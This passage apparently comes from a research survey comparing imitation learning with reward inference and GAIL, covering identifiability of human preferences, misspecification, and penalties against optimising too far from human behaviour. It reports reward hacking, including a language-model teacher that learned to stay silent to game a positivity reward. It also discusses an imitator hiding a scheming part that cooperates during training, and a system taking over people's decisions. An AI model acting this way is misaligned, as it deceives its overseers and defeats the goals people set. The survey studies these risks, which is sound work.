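The person would learn to stack slowly, and the robot could then copy that behaviour. Only the human chooses actions for their effects on the world, so Christiano thinks a carefully engineered catastrophe is much less likely. But the game works only if both players can do the task in the same way. For example, a person who can only walk and a robot that can only crawl have no common way to move. The human also has to understand what the evaluator is reacting to. *imitation and justification* adds that imitating a person may be harder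 than solving the problem itself, and that a helpful demonstrator may not be able to remove that extra difficulty. Christiano proposes the game but reports no test of it.

### A copy that plans

David Krueger (2019) raises a different worry in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, arguing that a very capable imitator might plan towards goals its demonstrator never had. People plan, so a good imitator of their decisions should learn something like a planning process, but probably not exactly the right one. For example, a person may plan only a limited number of steps ahead, while the imitator learns to plan without that limit. Krueger is unsure how much this matters, since the mistakes may be harmless.

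Cohen and Hutter say the worry arises because "achieve this goal optimally" is often a shorter description than "achieve this goal as a human would", so a learner that prefers simple explanations might adopt the former. They reply that the learner has to explain all its data, and no human has ever planned optimally in the sense of seizing the world's resources to ensure success. Even someone who spends hours agonising over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from such a planner. If a small change to the learned process would explain the data better, training will probably make that change.

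This reply is convincing for situations like those in the recordings. Planners with short and long horizons behave differently wherever a long plan would work better, and a large set of recordings should contain many such cases. The reply is weaker for situations that no demonstrator has faced, because both explanations may fit everything recorded so far.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason for caution about imitation. It studies an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every explanation of the demonstrator by how simple it is and how well it fits. In a new situation, this imitator cannot rule out some actions the demonstrator would never take, and simple ones should be especially hard for it to rule out. An imitator that only samples its actions would rarely choose them, but the danger is much greater if another process searches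 for them.

Cohen and Hutter also answer an argument about deception, which they adapt from Evan Hubinger and colleagues. An imitator might contain a part with its own goals that cooperates during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and misbehaves afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator would also need a part that computes what a human would do, and that during training the scheming part could only approve that output. A part that always approved would work equally well, so training should gradually remove the scheming part. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. Neither they nor Krueger test these claims experimentally.

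### Which choices were mistakes?

A system that infers a reward can outperform its demonstrator and adapt when circumstances change, as in the experiments with the moved wall and the disabled ant. The simulated experts in those experiments were good at their tasks, but to infer what people want, a system needs a model of how their choices differ from their wishes.

Suppose a person picks A over B 70% of the time. A common model makes the probability of choosing A

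P(A) = e^(βΔ) / (1 + e^(βΔ)),

where Δ is the reward of A minus the reward of B, and β measures rationality. A β of zero means choosing at random, a large β means almost always choosing the better option, and a negative β means tending to choose the worse one. Solving for the reward gap gives Δ = log(0.7/0.3)/β, or 0.85/β.

| Assumed β | Inferred reward gap | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|
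| 1 | 0.85 | A, but chooses with some noise |
| 2 | 0.42 | A, less strongly, and chooses more carefully |
| −1 | −0.85 | B, but tends to choose the wrong one |

All three rows predict the same 70%, so they fit the choices equally well, and even a million more choices would not show which row is correct. An imitator can choose A 70% of the time without knowing which is correct, but a system that tries to do better than the person has to decide whether to provide A or B every time. A negative β would be odd as a description of everything a person does, but not of a single habit, such as staying up for one more episode when you want to sleep.

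Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove more generally that behaviour alone does not determine a person's reward. They describe a person as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. Observing the person in more environments can reduce the ambiguity from reward shaping, but it may not reduce this ambiguity, because for any reward some planner can still account for the behaviour in all of them.

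One might hope that the simplest explanation is the right one. But if p and R explain the behaviour, so do their negatives: a person who wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. Describing this pair takes hardly any more information. Some explanations are about as short as any can be, yet useless:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- The person wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they do.
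- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always fails.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account of human biases would be much longer than the useless explanations. If so, preferring simple explanations would favour the useless ones.

In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence to mean that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites here. Inspecting her reasoning might show whether she was relying on the odds or on Bob's confidence, provided we knew what each part of it stood for.

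The theorem rules out inferring someone's wishes from behaviour alone, but not from behaviour combined with further assumptions, which people make whenever they guess what others want. In the 70% example, assuming that β is positive is enough to show that the person prefers A. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative assumptions" and hope that a few simple ones will be enough.

### How accurate must the model of error be?

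Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the assumed model of the demonstrator still allow an acceptable reward to be inferred from unlimited data. A reward is acceptable if it has the same optimal policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

- If the observer assumes that the person is optimal, the method has no guarantee against any departure from that assumption.
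- The Boltzmann model extends the formula above to sequences of choices. It gives the right optimal policies if the person takes the best actions more often than the others in every state. It ranks all policies correctly only if the sole mistake is the value of β.
- The maximum causal entropy model behind GAIL and AIRL ranks all policies correctly if the sole mistake is the weight on entropy.

To see the difference between the standards, suppose the person also picks C over D 70% of the time, but chooses carefully between A and B (β = 2) and carelessly between C and D (β = 1). A model with a single β correctly recommends A and C, but it treats the two preferences as equally strong when the preference for C is actually twice as strong. This matters if the system can provide only one of them.

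None of these models can guarantee either standard if the observer has the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 takes a prize worth 1 now instead of one worth 1.5 in five steps, because the later prize is worth only 0.89 to them today. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.99 will conclude that the later prize is worth at most 1.05.

These theorems require an exact match, so they don't show how much harm a small mistake does. Skalse and Abate expect the optimal policies to be similar if the assumed discount factor and dynamics are nearly right. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines how close the inferred reward stays to the true one, and notes that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of error.

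### What an optimiser does with a small error

A slightly wrong reward can do a lot of damage, because optimisation can push behaviour towards the cases where the reward is wrong. For example, if people's behaviour in some task falls into three kinds and a learned reward overrates the rarest, optimising that reward can lead an agent to choose the rarest kind too often.

| Behaviour | How often people do it | True reward | Learned reward |
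|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Odd | 1% | −1 | 2 |

The learned reward is right for 99% of what people do, and its correlation with the true reward across that behaviour is 0.83. An imitator behaves oddly 1% of the time and earns an average true reward of 0.49, while an optimiser of the learned reward always chooses the odd behaviour and earns −1.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking as what happens when a learned or hand-written reward correlates with the true one under some base policy, but optimising it leads to a lower true reward than the base policy earns. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed was a good proxy for short commutes when cars drove as people usually do, but the correlation broke down when the researchers trained a policy to maximise speed. They found the same pattern in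 simulations of pandemic control and blood glucose regulation, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback. These results are the clearest experimental support for the worry about optimisers, though the faulty rewards did not come from IRL.

A system that optimises an inferred reward may also have an incentive to change the person. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if the system models someone as irrational, it can score higher on that reward by taking over their decisions. An imitator doesn't have that incentive. This argument is theoretical and isn't backed by experiments.

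### Optimising close to an imitation

One compromise is to optimise the learned reward but penalise the policy for moving away from what people do. Laidlaw and colleagues compare the occupancy measures of the two policies, using the χ² divergence. When each measure adds up to one, this is

χ² = Σ ρ_π(s,a)² / ρ_base(s,a) − 1,

which is very large if the new policy often does something the base policy rarely does. With the strength given in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the penalty is

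σ √(1 − r²) √χ²,

where r is the correlation between the two rewards and σ is the standard deviation of the learned reward, both measured under the base policy. A more accurate reward therefore allows the policy to move further away. In the three-behaviour example, the best policy under this penalty is odd about 6% of the time and good otherwise. Its true reward is about 0.89, well above the imitator's 0.49.

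In all the environments Laidlaw and colleagues tested, penalising differences in occupancy led to higher true reward than penalising differences in action probabilities, which is the usual method for language models. They estimate the divergence in occupancy with a discriminator, as GAIL does, but their discriminator only limits how far the policy can move while it is trained to maximise a separate reward.

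The compromise is less safe if the base policy is only an imitation. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that an optimiser can then get nearly the maximum reward at a small KL penalty by waiting for a simple event that has never happened before. The imitator's predictions of what its demonstrator would do after such an event are uncertain, so switching to a simple new policy then incurs only a small penalty. More training data barely helps, because simple new events keep occurring.

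Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with a language model playing a teacher. Its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, and a second copy of the original model wrote those replies. They limited the teacher's KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. With 10 nats, an optimiser can always do something that the imitator would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. The teacher learned to say nothing, because the student often said nothing back and an empty reply counted as neutral. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat version's 85% of the time, and better than the 20-nat version's 89% of the time. The experiment shows an optimiser amplifying a simple behaviour that an imitator seldom produces, but not the clever pursuit of reward that the theorem describes, which Cohen and colleagues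 say is beyond the systems they used.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a more cautious imitator. It keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives 0.9 and 0.1, the imitator uses 0.6 and 0.1 and asks the demonstrator for help the remaining 30% of the time. If one of the models is correct, an action the demonstrator would never take gets probability zero. Requests for help become rarer over time, but nobody had a practical version to test in 2024.

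*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a similarly cautious agent that plans for reward. Over time, the agent's performance approaches or exceeds its mentor's, and it asks for help less and less. Only an informal argument and a toy example support the claim that it would do significantly better than some mentors.

### Where GAIL falls between the two

GAIL optimises a learned reward, as an agent trained by IRL does, but the reward changes in response to the policy. If GAIL's learner always chose the odd behaviour in the three-behaviour example, the best discriminator would output 0.99 for it, and the reward −log D would fall to 0.01. A fixed reward would stay at 2 however often the learner chose that behaviour. The good and mediocre behaviours would then have much higher rewards under GAIL than the odd one. Overusing any behaviour lowers its reward, and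 when the learner matches the expert perfectly, every behaviour has the same reward.

This protection requires the discriminator to keep training. When Ye and colleagues froze theirs, the language model learned to write longer and longer answers. The protection also requires a learner that can match the demonstrators. The slow block-stacking robot can't, so the reward never becomes constant, and GAIL keeps pushing the robot to look more like the person, even if that means failing at the task.

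Cohen and Hutter's argument therefore applies only partly to GAIL. They defend supervised learners trained to be as human-like as possible, and warn about agents that plan over the long term to be as competent as possible. GAIL also trains a policy to be human-like, but does so by reinforcement learning. A policy that matched its demonstrators exactly would be as safe as they are in the same environment. Before it reaches that point, its reward is imperfect, and it can exploit the discriminator's mistakes until further training corrects them.
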